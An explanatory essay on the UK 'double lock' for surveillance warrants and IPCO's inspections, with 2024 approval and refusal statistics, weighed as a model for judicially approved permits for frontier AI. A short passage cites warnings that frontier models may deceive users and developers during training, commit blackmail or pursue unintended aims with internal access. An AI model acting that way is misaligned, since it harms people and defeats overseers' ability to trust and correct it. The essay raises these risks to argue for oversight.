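# Judicial approval and inspection as a model for overseeing high-risk frontier AI

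## How the UK double lock works and what it would mean for AI

In the United Kingdom, an intelligence agency or police force that wants to intercept someone's calls and messages normally needs approval from two people outside it, an arrangement called the double lock. A government minister first decides whether a warrant is justified. A Judicial Commissioner, who is a serving or retired senior judge, then reviews that decision. Except in emergencies, the minister may not issue the warrant until the commissioner approves it. The double lock covers the most intrusive surveillance powers, including hacking phones and computers, where a police chief sometimes takes the minister's place. The Judicial Commissioners belong to the Investigatory Powers Commissioner's Office (IPCO), which also has inspectors who visit the agencies afterwards to check how they used their warrants.

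In a similar arrangement for the most dangerous AI work, a minister or regulator would decide whether a company may train or release a powerful model (the first lock), and a judge would have to approve that decision (the second lock). An inspectorate, a standing body of officials with legal power to visit the company, see its records and question its staff, would then check what the company did. Much of the difficulty in adapting the British system is that it checks the state, whereas an AI version would mainly check companies.

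### Where the system came from

In June 2013 Edward Snowden, a contractor for the US National Security Agency, leaked documents showing how much communications data American and British agencies were collecting in bulk. The following year the European Court of Justice struck down the EU directive that required phone and internet companies to keep customers' records. The UK Parliament passed an emergency replacement that would lapse at the end of 2016, and the government promised a full new law before then. Three reviews informed that law, the Investigatory Powers Act 2016. One was by the independent reviewer of terrorism legislation, one by a parliamentary committee and one by a think-tank panel. According to the Home Office (2023), they made 198 recommendations together, and all three agreed that the surveillance powers remained vital.

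Until then a minister alone issued interception warrants, and commissioners with judicial backgrounds reviewed them only afterwards. Parliament abolished those commissioners' offices and merged their three bodies into IPCO, which started work in September 2017. By December 2018 all warrants for these powers needed a judge's approval, as IPCO's *Safeguards governing investigatory powers now in effect* (2018) announced. The old Surveillance Commissioners already had to approve some police bugging before it began, so advance approval was not wholly new. A rival to the double lock would have had judges issue every warrant, with ministers certifying the need only where defence or foreign policy was at stake. Parliament instead kept the minister as first decision-maker, which leaves an elected politician answerable for each warrant.

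### One warrant from start to finish

The Home Office's *Interception of communications code of practice*, the official guidance for agencies, contains an example that can illustrate the whole procedure. Intelligence suggests that a British company is exporting in breach of sanctions. Nobody yet knows which employees are involved, and many work away from the office, so investigators want to intercept communications across the company's network.

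The agency first writes an application, which more than one of its own officials must scrutinise. The application must rest on one of three legal grounds: national security, preventing or detecting serious crime, or the country's economic well-being where that also bears on national security. Serious crime means, roughly, an offence for which an adult first offender could expect three years in prison, or one that involves violence, large financial gain or many people acting together. Officials explain which communications they want, what they expect to learn, why less intrusive methods would not be enough, and how far the operation will intrude on people of no interest to them. In the sanctions case, they must also justify targeting a whole company instead of a few individuals.

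They must present all this in a fair and balanced way and make reasonable efforts to include information that weakens their case. This is a version of the duty of candour, the legal duty to tell the judge or inspector the whole truth. It matters more here than in an ordinary court because the company does not know about the application and has nobody there to argue against it.

The application then goes to the Secretary of State, the senior minister responsible, usually through officials who question the agency first. IPCO's *Annual Report 2018* records this extra dialogue in many cases, including most novel or contentious ones. The minister may issue the warrant only after concluding that it is necessary on one of the legal grounds, that the interception is proportionate to what the agency hopes to achieve, and that satisfactory safeguards exist for copying, sharing and storing the material.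 A minister who is travelling can have a senior official sign the warrant, but must still authorise it personally. If the minister refuses, the application ends there, because judges review only decisions to issue warrants.

A Judicial Commissioner then receives the same application the minister saw. The judge can demand more information through the minister's department, so that officials can work out whether the minister needs to see the answer too. If the judge approves, the minister issues the warrant and interception can begin. A judge who refuses must give written reasons. The minister can then drop the warrant or ask the Investigatory Powers Commissioner, the senior judge who heads IPCO, to decide. If the Commissioner also refuses, the Act provides no further appeal.

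In urgent cases, the minister can issue a warrant at once, and a Judicial Commissioner must decide within three working days whether to approve it. The Home Office gives the example of a suspected arms dealer who books a two-day visit to Britain and will arrive in 24 hours. The warrant lapses after five working days unless it is renewed. If the judge refuses approval, the warrant ends immediately and the minister cannot appeal to the Investigatory Powers Commissioner. The agency must stop as soon as it reasonably can, and the judge may order it to destroy what it collected or limit how it uses the material. What the agency did before the refusal remains lawful. The emergency route works tolerably well for surveillance because a judge can undo much of the harm later by having the recordings destroyed.

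An ordinary warrant lasts six months. During the last 30 days, the agency can apply to renew it, explaining what the interception has produced and why more is needed. The minister and a judge must both approve the renewal again. While the warrant is in force, the agency must keep checking whether it is still justified. If investigators discover that only three people at the exporting company were involved, the minister or an official should cancel the company-wide warrant, and the agency should seek narrower ones.

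Smaller changes need less approval. If the company sets up new email addresses, a senior person at the agency can add them without going back to the judge. Some warrants cover several people in a single investigation. A minister or senior official can add another suspect to one of these and only has to notify a Judicial Commissioner, unless the change involves legislators, lawyers' privileged communications or journalists' confidential material. The judge therefore examines a warrant's original scope much more closely than later additions, which are largely left to the inspectors to check.

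### How closely the judge looks

The standard of review is the degree of scrutiny a judge applies to someone else's decision. Under section 23 of the Investigatory Powers Act 2016, the Judicial Commissioner reviews the minister's conclusions on necessity and proportionality. The commissioner must apply the same principles as a court would on an application for judicial review, and must review the conclusions carefully enough to comply with the Act's general duties on privacy.

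Judicial review is how British courts ordinarily check the decisions of public bodies. The New Law Journal sets out its classic grounds, from a 1985 House of Lords case about GCHQ, the signals intelligence agency. A court may quash a decision if the public body abused its power, failed to act fairly, or reached a conclusion so irrational that no reasonable body could have reached it. It may not quash a decision merely because it would have decided differently. Even the lawyers Jowell and Lester, who argued for adding principles such as proportionality, said they did not want judges to review decisions on their merits, according to the 2026 *Public Law Lecture by Lord Justice Singh*.

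In the sanctions case, the minister has approved interception across the whole company because nobody knows who arranged the exports. A judge deciding afresh might find this premature and refuse simply because he or she would rather start with the export manager's phone, but a Judicial Commissioner cannot refuse on that basis. The Commissioner asks whether the evidence supports the minister's conclusion and whether a narrower warrant would have achieved the same thing. If investigators show convincingly that they cannot identify the employees without first seeing the traffic, the Commissioner should approve the warrant. If nobody considered the narrower option, the Commissioner has good grounds to refuse, even though a better-argued application might succeed later.

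In practice the line between the two approaches is thinner than that example suggests. Computer Weekly's *Regulator takes tougher line than expected on surveillance warrants* reported in 2018 on guidance from the first Commissioner, Sir Adrian Fulford. Fulford rejected the idea that judges should stop at bare irrationality. They would ask four questions where fundamental rights were involved:

- whether the objective is important enough to justify limiting a right
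- whether the measure has a rational connection to that objective
- whether a less intrusive measure would have served
- whether the result strikes a fair balance between the individual and the community

A judge who works through these seriously gets fairly close to the merits. But the same guidance gave ministers "a very wide margin of judgment" on whether a warrant serves national security or foreign policy aims, so judges defer most on the questions they know least about. The guidance also does not bind the judges, as IPCO's *Advisory Notice on the Approval of Warrants, Authorisations and Notices* states.

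Under this standard, a judge would examine a regulator's reasons for permitting a model, but would not test the model or independently estimate how dangerous it is. If the regulator had misunderstood the technology but its reasons looked sound, the judge might well miss the mistake.

### Inspectors, technical advisers and the tribunal

Approval comes before any interception, so it can only concern what an agency says it will do. The Investigatory Powers Act 2016 requires IPCO to keep the later use of the powers under review through audits, inspections and investigations. Officials and telecoms companies must give the Commissioners any documents and information they require, and access to systems where needed. IPCO inspects on its own initiative. It oversees about 600 public authorities and carried out 393 inspections in 2024, according to its *Annual Report of the Investigatory Powers Commissioner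 2024* (2025). In this work the Commissioners must avoid jeopardising operations or unduly impeding an agency's effectiveness, but that restriction does not apply when they decide whether to approve a warrant.

Approval and inspection also reinforce each other. Inspectors who find that an agency has broken the rules can tell the Judicial Commissioners, who may then be less willing to take its next application on trust. Computer Weekly described this as a deterrent against leaving awkward facts out of applications.

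Much of the inspectors' work involves errors that agencies report themselves. A "relevant error" is a public authority's failure to comply with the surveillance rules that the Commissioners oversee, of a kind listed in an official code. In interception cases, it can occur only after the interception has started. Examples include mistyping a phone number and listening to a stranger, or keeping material longer than the agency needs it. The agency must report the error within ten working days of establishing that it happened.

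A serious error is a relevant error that has caused significant prejudice or harm to the person concerned. A breach of that person's human rights is not enough on its own. If the Commissioner finds that an error was serious and that disclosure is in the public interest, they must tell the person affected. Only a public authority can commit a relevant error, so a phone company's mistake in carrying out a warrant does not count, however much damage it does. Definitions adapted for AI would have to include companies' mistakes, since those would be the main concern.

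The judges are lawyers, and much of what they approve is technically obscure, so a Technology Advisory Panel helps them. Computer Weekly describes it as six experts, chaired by the computer scientist Dame Muffy Calder, who advise the Commissioner and the judges on developments in technology. Panel members do not approve or refuse warrants. The judges can also take legal advice from an independent barrister, which slightly offsets the lack of an opposing voice.

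People, companies and other organisations that think an agency has spied on them unlawfully can complain to the Investigatory Powers Tribunal, a separate body of judges and senior lawyers. It is the only tribunal that can hear human rights claims against the intelligence services, and it can demand whatever information it needs to establish the facts. But people rarely learn that a warrant named them, so most have no reason to complain. When the Commissioner tells someone about a serious error, the Commissioner must also tell them about any right they have to go to the Tribunal.

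In *Hybrid institutions in the national security constitution*, the legal scholar Paul Scott treats the commissioners, old and new, as "hybrid" institutions that oversee national security work for which the executive keeps primary responsibility. An AI version would need a different kind of hybrid, because a private developer would have primary responsibility.

### What an AI company might need permission to do

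Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, so the models it covers change over time. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) distinguishes them from narrow systems that process insurance claims or recognise faces, which existing law regulates more fully. It warns that frontier systems may soon operate with unprecedented autonomy, be capable of crimes such as blackmail, and deceive their users and developers, including during training. Three activities could require a permit.

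The earliest point at which approval could be required is before the training run, the computation in which a model acquires its abilities. Thousands of specialised chips work for weeks or months, repeatedly adjusting the model's weights, the billions of numbers that constitute it, until it performs well. Developers can predict some of the model's abilities, but they discover many only by testing it afterwards. The argument for requiring approval before the run is that by the time anyone knows the model is dangerous, it already exists and could be stolen. Large runs are also few and conspicuous enough for a government to count. A US executive order of 2023, since revoked, required companies to report models trained with more than 10^26 operations, which Lawfare noted was more than any model had used at the time. The arguments against are that a training run by itself does not harm the public,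 that the amount of computation is a crude guide to danger, and that a judge would have to rule on a prediction of what the model will be able to do.

Release means making a model available outside the company, either as an online service or by publishing the weights. The danger is easier to see here, since a model that can find security flaws in software will also find them for criminals. A company can withdraw an online service, but neither the company nor a court can recall published weights from everyone who has copied them. In April 2026 the AI developer Anthropic judged its Mythos model too dangerous for the general public and restricted access to a few dozen chosen parties, as HSF Kramer's *License to model* (2026) recounts. Anthropic made that decision itself, whereas a permit system would take such decisions away from developers. Delaying release also has drawbacks, because defenders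 want to use the same model to find and patch flaws in their own software before attackers find them.

Companies also use models internally to write software and do research, sometimes without ever releasing them. A permit that applied only at release would not cover this use. A model with access to its developer's code and computers could do damage there if it pursued aims nobody intended, and staff could misuse it without any outsider noticing. But internal use has no single event for a judge to approve, because an engineer might simply start using a half-finished model. Inspection seems better suited to internal use, perhaps with a permit for particular kinds of access.

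### Has anyone proposed a double lock for AI?

Web searches, which were not exhaustive, turned up no proposal to make a judge's approval a condition of training or releasing an AI model, though one may well exist in the academic literature. However, people have repeatedly proposed one half of the British arrangement or the other.

Proposals for approving AI usually give the decision to an agency. ControlAI, a campaign group, wants a British regulator to issue licences, including one for data centres above a set computing speed. The AI Now Institute takes as its model the US Food and Drug Administration, which must approve a medicine before a drug company can market it. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) discusses a weaker framework, in which a US government body would have to evaluate each model before release but could not block it.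 Developers could release a model without the evaluation if the evaluators missed their deadline.

Other writers concentrate on inspection. GovAI's *The Case for Supervising Frontier AI Developers* begins with the example of bank supervisors, who can read internal documents, interview employees at every level and require changes when they see a worrying pattern. *Dedicated continuous supervision of AI companies* cites a suggestion by Wills that supervisors should also be able to prohibit, delay or undo the deployment of a frontier model. Supervisors would then handle both approval and inspection, with no judge involved.

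Courts mostly enter this debate at a later stage. *Governing AI R&D* (2025) examines how American companies might challenge restrictions on dangerous models under the First Amendment, the Fourteenth Amendment and administrative law. In those cases, a judge decides whether the restrictions themselves are valid after a company sues. LawAI's *Advice and Consent for Major Governmental AI Deployments* is closer to the UK double lock in one respect, because it would check the government's own use of AI, but it therefore does not cover private developers.

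Neither Britain nor the United States has a statutory first lock to build on. According to Ritchie's *Burnham should regulate AI at the model level*, Britain regulates how people use AI but not how models are developed. In the United States, the executive has controlled some releases in 2026 without explicit authority from Congress, an arrangement the Center for American Progress calls the functional equivalent of a licensing regime. A double lock would therefore require a legislature to create both the regulator's power and the judge's.

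The literature on supervision offers the strongest hint that a second lock might be worth having. *Regulatory Supervision of Frontier AI Developers* observes that supervisors have real power, sometimes with limited accountability or oversight, but often use it effectively. Requiring a judge's approval would supply some of the missing accountability, but it could also slow down supervisors who were already doing the job well.

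## What judges approve, question and refuse

In 2024 the Judicial Commissioners refused 13 of the applications that needed their approval. IPCO publishes the numbers for each power, which the table groups into fewer rows.

| Type of application | Put to a commissioner | Refused |
|---|---|---|
| Intercepting communications | 3,059 | 1 |
| Hacking phones and computers (equipment interference) | 3,036 | 8 |
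| Bugging homes and private vehicles | 515 | 0 |
| Examining one target's data within material collected in bulk | 209 | 0 |
| Holding bulk personal datasets | 159 | 1 |
| Keeping legally privileged material | 144 | 3 |
| Bulk interception, hacking and communications data | 80 | 0 |
| Identifying journalists' sources from communications data | 13 | 0 |
| **Total** | **7,215** | **13** |

Thirteen refusals out of 7,215 is about 0.18%. The total leaves out 658 authorisations for informants and undercover officers to take part in crime, because the authorities only have to notify a commissioner of those. It also leaves out renewals for long-serving undercover police officers, which IPCO counts separately. Commissioners decided 102 of these and refused none, so including them would barely change the rate.

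Hacking applications failed about eight times as often as interception applications. IPCO does not publish the reasons, and with numbers this small, a single badly prepared operation could account for most of the gap. Hacking applications may also get less scrutiny before they reach a judge. A minister decides on interception, usually after departmental officials have questioned the agency, whereas a police chief can make the first decision on the police's own hacking. If so, a judge reviewing the decisions of a well-staffed AI regulator might have little reason to refuse them.

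Before refusing an application, commissioners can consult IPCO's lawyers, inspectors and technical advisers, and if that does not settle the matter they can go back to the applicant. They went back to the applicant in 93 cases in 2024. In most of these, the applicant supplied enough information or revised the application, and the commissioner could then approve it. IPCO does not say how many applicants only explained themselves and how many had to ask for less. Queries and refusals together affected at most 106 applications, under 1.5% of the total in the table, and fewer if any of the 93 queries ended in a refusal.

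The judges do not have long for each application. In October 2024, IPCO cut the number of commissioners from 15 to 13 and each one's annual commitment from 90 days to 80. That leaves 1,040 working days a year, or about seven of the decisions in the table per day, at roughly an hour each. The judges actually have less time than that, because they also support inspections and, in 2024, reviewed 3,265 statements justifying new targets under an agreement that lets British authorities obtain data directly from American companies. An hour may be plenty for renewing a familiar warrant, but it seems short for a new kind of hacking operation.

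### Urgent warrants

In 2024, about one in seven interception and hacking warrants were urgent, so they took effect with only the issuer's approval and a judge decided on them up to three working days later. Urgent warrants made up 264 of the 3,058 interception warrants (8.6%) and 565 of the 3,028 hacking warrants (18.7%).

A commissioner who refuses an urgent warrant has to halt an operation that is already running, which is presumably harder than declining to let one start. IPCO does not report refusals of urgent warrants separately, so outsiders cannot check whether judges are more reluctant to refuse them.

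Applicants also have a reason to exaggerate urgency when it gets them a faster answer. IPCO found that police forces seeking communications data, the records of who contacted whom, when and from where, were overusing a priority grade that is meant for urgent operational needs and promises a decision within six hours. Those requests still need independent approval in advance, so the abuse takes up IPCO's time but does not avoid its scrutiny. But an urgent warrant can be used for a few days before a judge reviews it. An AI developer racing a competitor would have at least as strong a motive to claim urgency.

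### Are the judges a rubber stamp?

Judges who agree with the government 99.8% of the time can seem to be rubber-stamping its requests, and America's surveillance court has faced the same accusation for decades. The usual reply is that applicants know a judge will read the application, so they prepare it more carefully, narrow it or never send it. On this view, the few refusals are mistakes that got past several earlier checks.

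The refusal rate cannot show whether the judges are a rubber stamp or have a real effect, because it should be low in either case. If they are a rubber stamp, weak applications should fare about as well as strong ones, and agencies should have behaved much the same before the double lock as after it. If they have a real effect, agencies should be dropping or rewriting weak applications before submission, and the judges' questions should lead to narrower warrants.

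IPCO's own handling of communications data shows that refusal rates can be misleading. Officials called Authorising Individuals, who are not judges, decide most of these requests. In 2024 they received 329,098 applications and rejected 65, or 0.02% of their decisions. The judges' refusal rate is about nine times as high. But the Authorising Individuals also sent back 29,129 applications for more work, or 9% of decisions, and applicants withdrew another 8,558. The most common reason for sending an application back was that the applicant had not shown the request was necessary. The second was proportionality, and many of the others were clerical, such as wrong dates.

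Outright rejections of communications data requests fell from 244 in 2020 to 65 in 2024, while applications rose by 45%. Applicants may have learned what the officials wanted, or the officials may now return applications they would once have rejected. IPCO's report for 2025, published on 29 October 2026, records 349,097 applications, of which 316,961 were authorised, according to *UK Minister Defends Investigatory Powers as Act's 10th Anniversary Nears* (EconoTimes, 2026). That is about 91%, up from 89% the year before. Neither that article nor *British spy agency cannot account for thousands of data storage devices* (Martin, 2026) gives the judges' refusals for 2025.

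For warrants, the closest equivalent to a returned application is a query, and the 93 queries amount to only 1.3% of the applications in the table. The published numbers fit two explanations. Lawyers and ministers may have already removed most of the faults by the time a judge sees the papers, or the judges may ask fewer questions than they should.

There is some direct evidence that IPCO changes applications before agencies submit them. A 2024 law created a lighter regime for datasets in which people have little or no expectation of privacy, and allowed commissioners to approve whole categories of them. Shortly before it took effect, the intelligence agencies showed IPCO some draft applications, and IPCO objected to how the drafts defined the categories. If the agencies then fixed the definitions, the statistics would not show a refusal or even a query. This is only one example, and it concerned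 a new power, where applicants had most reason to ask for guidance.

The record on undercover policing is harder to interpret. When a police force wants to keep an officer undercover beyond 12 months, IPCO inspects the operation and writes a report before a judicial commissioner decides. The commissioner therefore has an independent account of the facts, which most warrant applications lack. Commissioners decided 482 of these renewals between 2020 and 2024 and refused none. This may be because forces end doubtful deployments before the inspectors arrive, but a sceptic could fairly doubt whether any amount of scrutiny would lead to a refusal.

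Occasionally the target of a warrant can challenge it in court. In 2020 the National Crime Agency obtained a hacking warrant for an operation against EncroChat, an encrypted phone network popular with criminals. People caught by the operation later argued that the agency needed a different kind of warrant, and that one warrant could not cover the network's users as a "single investigation". The Investigatory Powers Tribunal rejected their case, and in September 2024 the Court of Appeal refused permission to appeal. The approval therefore survived a challenge by lawyers who had a strong reason to look for flaws. But the case was unusually prominent, and a judge may well have taken more care over it than over a routine renewal.

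Comparing the number of warrants before and after the reform does not help much either. Ministers issued 2,795 interception warrants in 2014, when no judge had to approve them, and there were 3,058 in 2024. A strong deterrent might have reduced the number, but crime, terrorism and technology also changed a lot over the decade.

IPCO could publish or collect several kinds of data that would be more informative:

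- **What followed each query.** If most applicants had to drop targets or accept a shorter list of methods, the judges are changing outcomes. If most only added a missing paragraph, the effect is small.
- **Applications that agencies and ministers stopped themselves.** A rise after the double lock began would support the idea that applicants anticipate the judge.
- **Second opinions.** Another commissioner could decide a random sample of approved applications without knowing the first result. Frequent disagreement would mean that approval depends heavily on who is on duty.
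- **Test cases.** IPCO could mix in fictional applications with a known flaw, in the way that security agencies test airport screeners with fake bombs. Judges might well object to this, but it would measure the thing in dispute most directly.

An AI permit system would need such data even more. If it handled 20 applications a year and judges refused them at the British rate, the first refusal would come after about 28 years on average. The public could learn almost nothing from the refusal count, so a regulator would have to publish what applicants changed or withdrew, and why. No measure of the judges' diligence would reveal approvals based on false assurances from the applicant, such as those MI5 gave for years.

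### The argument over the judge's test

Refusals may also be rare because the law requires judges to defer. When the government published its draft bill in November 2015, critics quickly noticed that commissioners were to apply "judicial review" principles. David Davis, a Conservative MP and civil-liberties campaigner, complained that the judge would check that ministers had followed the right procedure but would not check the evidence. The campaign group Liberty took a similar view and wanted the judge to decide independently whether each warrant was necessary and proportionate.

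The barrister Lord Pannick answered in *The Times* that judicial review is flexible. Judges look harder at a decision the more it interferes with someone's rights, so they would examine an intrusive warrant closely. Ministers preferred this test partly because a judge who decided each case afresh would be doing a political job without being answerable to voters.

Both sides had a point, because "judicial review" covers a wide range of scrutiny and the draft did not specify where in that range a commissioner's review should fall. Labour, led on the bill by Andy Burnham and Keir Starmer, pressed for a tougher test. In June 2016 the government kept the words "judicial review" but added a duty to consider each case carefully enough to protect privacy. Neither phrase defines when a judge should overrule a minister. Fulford's 2018 guidance provided much of the answer by adopting the closer, four-question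 approach, but a future Commissioner could replace it without asking Parliament.

IPCO's description of another part of its work suggests that Davis was too pessimistic. IPCO also oversees how British agencies deal with detainees held by foreign governments. An agency that sees a real risk of torture or other mistreatment may have to ask a minister whether to proceed. IPCO examines the process that informs the minister's decision but, "unlike in other aspects of our work", does not review the decision itself on judicial review grounds. So IPCO regards the double lock as more than a check on procedure. This is its own account, however, and outsiders rarely see a commissioner's reasoning.

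In a few areas, judicial commissioners do weigh the public interest themselves. One is legally privileged material, meaning confidential communications between lawyers and their clients. If an agency obtains some and wants to keep it, a commissioner must decide whether the public interest in keeping it outweighs the interest in confidentiality. From 2018 to 2024, commissioners approved 853 of 872 such requests. They refused about 2.2%, roughly 12 times the overall refusal rate for 2024.

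That difference fits the critics' argument that judges refuse more when the decision is theirs. But better information might explain the higher refusal rate just as well. The judge here knows what the agency has collected and how it proposes to use it, whereas for most warrants a judge has to predict what surveillance will find. This matters when choosing between permits for AI training runs and permits for releases, because a judge would have test results to consider for a release but mostly forecasts for a training run.

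Judicial commissioners refused no requests to identify journalists' sources in 2024, even though they must find an overriding public interest before police can use communications data for this purpose. In one case, an anonymous caller had told a regional newspaper the location of two explosive devices, and police asked for records of the paper's incoming calls over one hour. Any of those callers might have been a legitimate source, so police needed a commissioner's approval, which they received. Few judges would probably have refused. Police may have limited the request to an hour because they expected a judge to object to anything wider, or because that was all they needed.

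### What the Strasbourg court requires

In *Big Brother Watch and Others v United Kingdom* (2021), the European Court of Human Rights made independent approval a legal requirement for bulk interception. Campaign groups and journalists had challenged the mass collection that Snowden exposed. The case concerned the law in force before the 2016 Act.

The court's Grand Chamber accepted that states may intercept communications in bulk but required "end-to-end safeguards". The authorities must assess at each stage whether the measures are necessary and proportionate. A body independent of the executive must authorise the interception at the outset, when the state defines its purpose and scope. Independent bodies must supervise the interception while it runs and be able to review it afterwards. The court described approval by a judge as an important safeguard but did not require it, so an independent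 panel could also give the approval.

British law had failed in three ways. Nobody independent of the government authorised the warrants. The applications did not describe the categories of search terms, or selectors, that analysts would use to pick out messages. And analysts did not need prior internal approval to use selectors linked to a particular person, such as an email address. The court valued the old commissioner's supervision and the tribunal, but held that they could not make up for these gaps. Good inspection alone was therefore not enough, at least where a state was intercepting private messages on a huge scale. The ruling protects people from intrusion by the state and would not oblige a government to put AI permits before a judge.

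The double lock fixes the first failure, but it is less clear whether it gives the judge real control over the scope of bulk warrants. Each of these warrants must list the operational purposes for which analysts may examine the material. In 2024 the intelligence agencies relied on the full range of purposes in the vast majority of their bulk warrants, and no agency has ever applied to modify one. Commissioners approved all 27 bulk interception warrants that year. IPCO was satisfied that the purposes met the legal test, but it has been discussing with the government whether the list should be more specific. If nearly every warrant relies on the whole list, the list does little to help a judge narrow any of them.

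In the same judgment, the court found too little protection for journalists, and the government amended the Act in 2024. An analyst who wants to find confidential journalistic material or identify a source now needs a commissioner's approval before selecting content from bulk interception. Commissioners gave eight such approvals in 2024, and 15 more under a similar rule for material from bulk hacking.

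### Technical advice for the judges

A commissioner who does not understand a hacking method cannot easily judge whether a less intrusive one would work. The Technology Advisory Panel exists partly for this reason. It keeps the judges up to date on technology and has a legal duty to advise on techniques for using the powers while interfering less with privacy. Judges have to consider a similar question when they assess proportionality.

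Calder's colleagues on the panel in 2024 were Daryl Burns, John Davies, Karen Danesi, Richard Mortier and Dame Alison Etheridge. The members come from universities, government and industry, and each leads on some of the current and emerging technologies the panel covers. They also joined inspections at MI5, MI6, GCHQ, the National Crime Agency and two police forces, partly to advise the inspectors and partly to learn how the agencies work in practice. Watching an agency use a tool allows the panel to tell a judge more than it could from reading the agency's description alone.

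Much of the panel's recent work has been about AI. It helped IPCO decide which AI systems fall within its oversight, including tools that help write warrant applications or analyse data obtained under warrants. IPCO also commented on a draft official code, which suggested that using a dataset to build and test machine-learning models might help show that people had little expectation of privacy in it. IPCO agreed that this use was relevant but said it might support the opposite conclusion, depending on the model's purpose.

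The panel can advise on individual applications, but IPCO does not publish how often commissioners ask it to, or whether its advice has ever changed a decision. Most of the work IPCO describes is general, consisting of briefings, workshops, inspections and research. That may be enough when the technology is one consideration among several and the legal test concerns a person's privacy. Most of an AI case would rest on technical evidence, and the judge would probably need advisers who had examined the particular model and could dispute the developer's tests.

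## What inspections and error reports have found

IPCO learns what happens after approval from its inspectors and from the errors that authorities report. It groups its 393 inspections from 2024 by type of organisation.

| Type of organisation | Inspections in 2024 |
|---|---|
| Police and other law enforcement agencies | 157 |
| Local authorities | 84 |
| Prisons | 53 |
| Intelligence agencies and the Ministry of Defence | 36 |
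| Departments whose ministers issue warrants | 4 |
| Other public bodies | 59 |
| **Total** | **393** |

Each visit by a team counts as one inspection, so a police force that uses several powers can be counted more than once. The three intelligence agencies and the Ministry of Defence account for only 9% of the total, but that is about nine inspections each. Local authorities use their powers sparingly, and since 2023 IPCO has asked them for a written account before deciding whether to inspect remotely or in person. An AI inspectorate would probably resemble the intelligence side of this work, visiting each of a handful of companies several times a year.

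### What happens during an inspection

IPCO's review of undercover policing in 2024 shows how it carries out inspections. An inspector visited every undercover unit in the country, interviewed its staff, completed a purpose-written questionnaire and examined a selection of its operations. The inspectors read the authorisations and risk assessments, and looked at how managers supervised the work and checked its quality. They made 17 recommendations, and the chief constable who leads on undercover policing nationally accepted all of them.

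An inspector who reads a selection of files can easily miss a single bad operation. Sampling is better at catching bad habits, which should turn up in several files. IPCO reviews all of the most sensitive cases instead of sampling them. Police used four informants under 18 in 2024, and inspectors examined and reported on each case. They found no authorisation that was inappropriate or unnecessary, but IPCO had to point out that cost-effectiveness is not a proper reason for using a child.

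Much of the inspectors' work is comparing files with the official codes. The code says that permission for undercover officers to take part in crimes must set clear limits, but inspectors found some permissions that described the crimes only in general terms. In another case, the prison service obtained authority for a covert device with an application that did not say where the device would be or properly describe it. Officials had reportedly briefed the minister in person, but the code requires the details in writing. Inspectors cannot check a spoken briefing afterwards, and they would have the same problem with an AI company that settled its safety questions in meetings and kept no minutes.

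Interviews can also show whether staff understand the rules. Between March and August 2024, inspectors visited 11 Scottish prisons and interviewed security managers, analysts, and the staff who monitor prisoners' calls and handle their mail. Practice varied between prisons, and many staff were working without clear guidance. The prison service therefore could not show that its monitoring was necessary and proportionate. IPCO listed 12 points for it to act on, including keeping a proper record of why staff listen to particular calls, and planned to follow them up in 2025.

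Anyone with serious concerns, including current and former employees, can also report them directly to IPCO. It received only three new disclosures in 2024, although it oversees some 600 authorities. The Commissioner found no substance in one, closed another for lack of information and was still investigating the third, which concerned the prison and probation service. Staff may have little to complain about, may not know that they can complain, or may not want to risk it.

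### Getting hold of the documents

During an inspection of the Foreign Office in November 2023, IPCO learned of documents it had not seen, although applications for some overseas operations explicitly referred to them. It asked for the documents, but the Foreign Secretary refused in July 2024, saying they fell outside IPCO's remit. His department suggested that a summary of his conclusions was enough. No public authority had ever refused the Commissioner a document before.

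Sir Brian Leveson, the current Commissioner, reviewed the decision and concluded that the minister was wrong. By then there was a new Foreign Secretary, and Leveson sent him his reasoning and a formal request under the legal power to compel disclosure. The documents arrived in September 2024, about ten months after the inspection. The change of minister may have helped as much as the legal power did. IPCO maintains that it decides which documents are relevant. An AI inspectorate would need the same rule in its statute, because a developer would want to protect commercial secrets and avoid embarrassment. Ten months would also be a long time to wait for a safety assessment of a model already in use.

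IPCO also used its power to demand information in a dispute with MI5. An ordinary interception warrant collects future messages for up to six months. A request to an American company under the UK-US agreement can also obtain stored messages, sometimes from several years earlier. IPCO thought MI5 was giving too little consideration to this extra intrusion. MI5 replied that the judges only had to consider whether it was right to target the person, and offered to let inspectors look at the time periods later.

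Leveson did not accept this. He required MI5 and every other authority to tell the judges what period of stored data they were requesting, and MI5 was making the changes by the end of 2024. This seems to be one of the better arguments for housing judges and inspectors together, because IPCO could change what the judges would see without having to settle the legal argument with MI5.

### Thousands of missing storage devices

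In 2023 IPCO asked MI5 and GCHQ to review how they issued and tracked removable media, such as USB sticks, tablets and laptops, that might hold data from covert surveillance. Each agency was missing a considerable number of devices. Some of these may have held top-secret material, although most were encrypted or needed a PIN. IPCO attributed the losses to poor systems for recording who had taken a device and whether they had returned it. The remedies included recording why each person needed a device and tracking it until its return.

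In the report for 2025, Leveson was still complaining about GCHQ's missing devices. Martin reported in October 2026 that the agency estimated its losses as "in the thousands" and had not worked out how many devices were missing, where they were or whether it could recover them. *GCHQ cannot find thousands of USB sticks. Could you find yours?* (Heaton, 2026) quotes Leveson's complaint that, years after he first raised the matter, GCHQ "still cannot tell me" what had happened. IPCO does not allege that any device reached an adversary. GCHQ's spokesperson would not tell Martin whether the agency knew of anyone gaining unauthorised access to one.

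GCHQ treated this mainly as a problem with its records. The spokesperson said the old system was "not sufficiently robust" to track registered items, and that the agency had taken all the steps needed to correct the issue. GCHQ has reportedly fully audited the devices it holds, and Heaton says it is introducing automated tracking.

GCHQ and Leveson could both be right, since GCHQ may have both flawed records and lost devices. Some of the missing devices may be in a drawer or have been shredded without a record. Until GCHQ can say how many, the Commissioner cannot tell how much sensitive data is at risk. Better tracking should prevent further losses, but it cannot show where the old devices went, and an audit of the devices in the building will not find those outside it.

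IPCO did well to find the problem, which it did by asking a specific question about a mundane subject. Getting the problem fixed was much harder, and IPCO appears to have relied on repeated questioning followed by public criticism. A stronger sanction exists in principle, since a minister may issue an interception warrant only if satisfactory arrangements exist for storing the material. But stopping GCHQ's interception because of missing USB sticks could do more harm than the loss of the sticks, and GCHQ presumably knows this.

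An AI inspectorate would face the same difficulty if its only serious threat was to shut down a model that hospitals or government departments depended on. It would need smaller penalties that it could credibly impose, such as fines or a ban on starting the next training run until the company fixed the fault. Some faults could not be fixed. If a developer lost track of copies of a dangerous model's weights, improving its register would not recover them.

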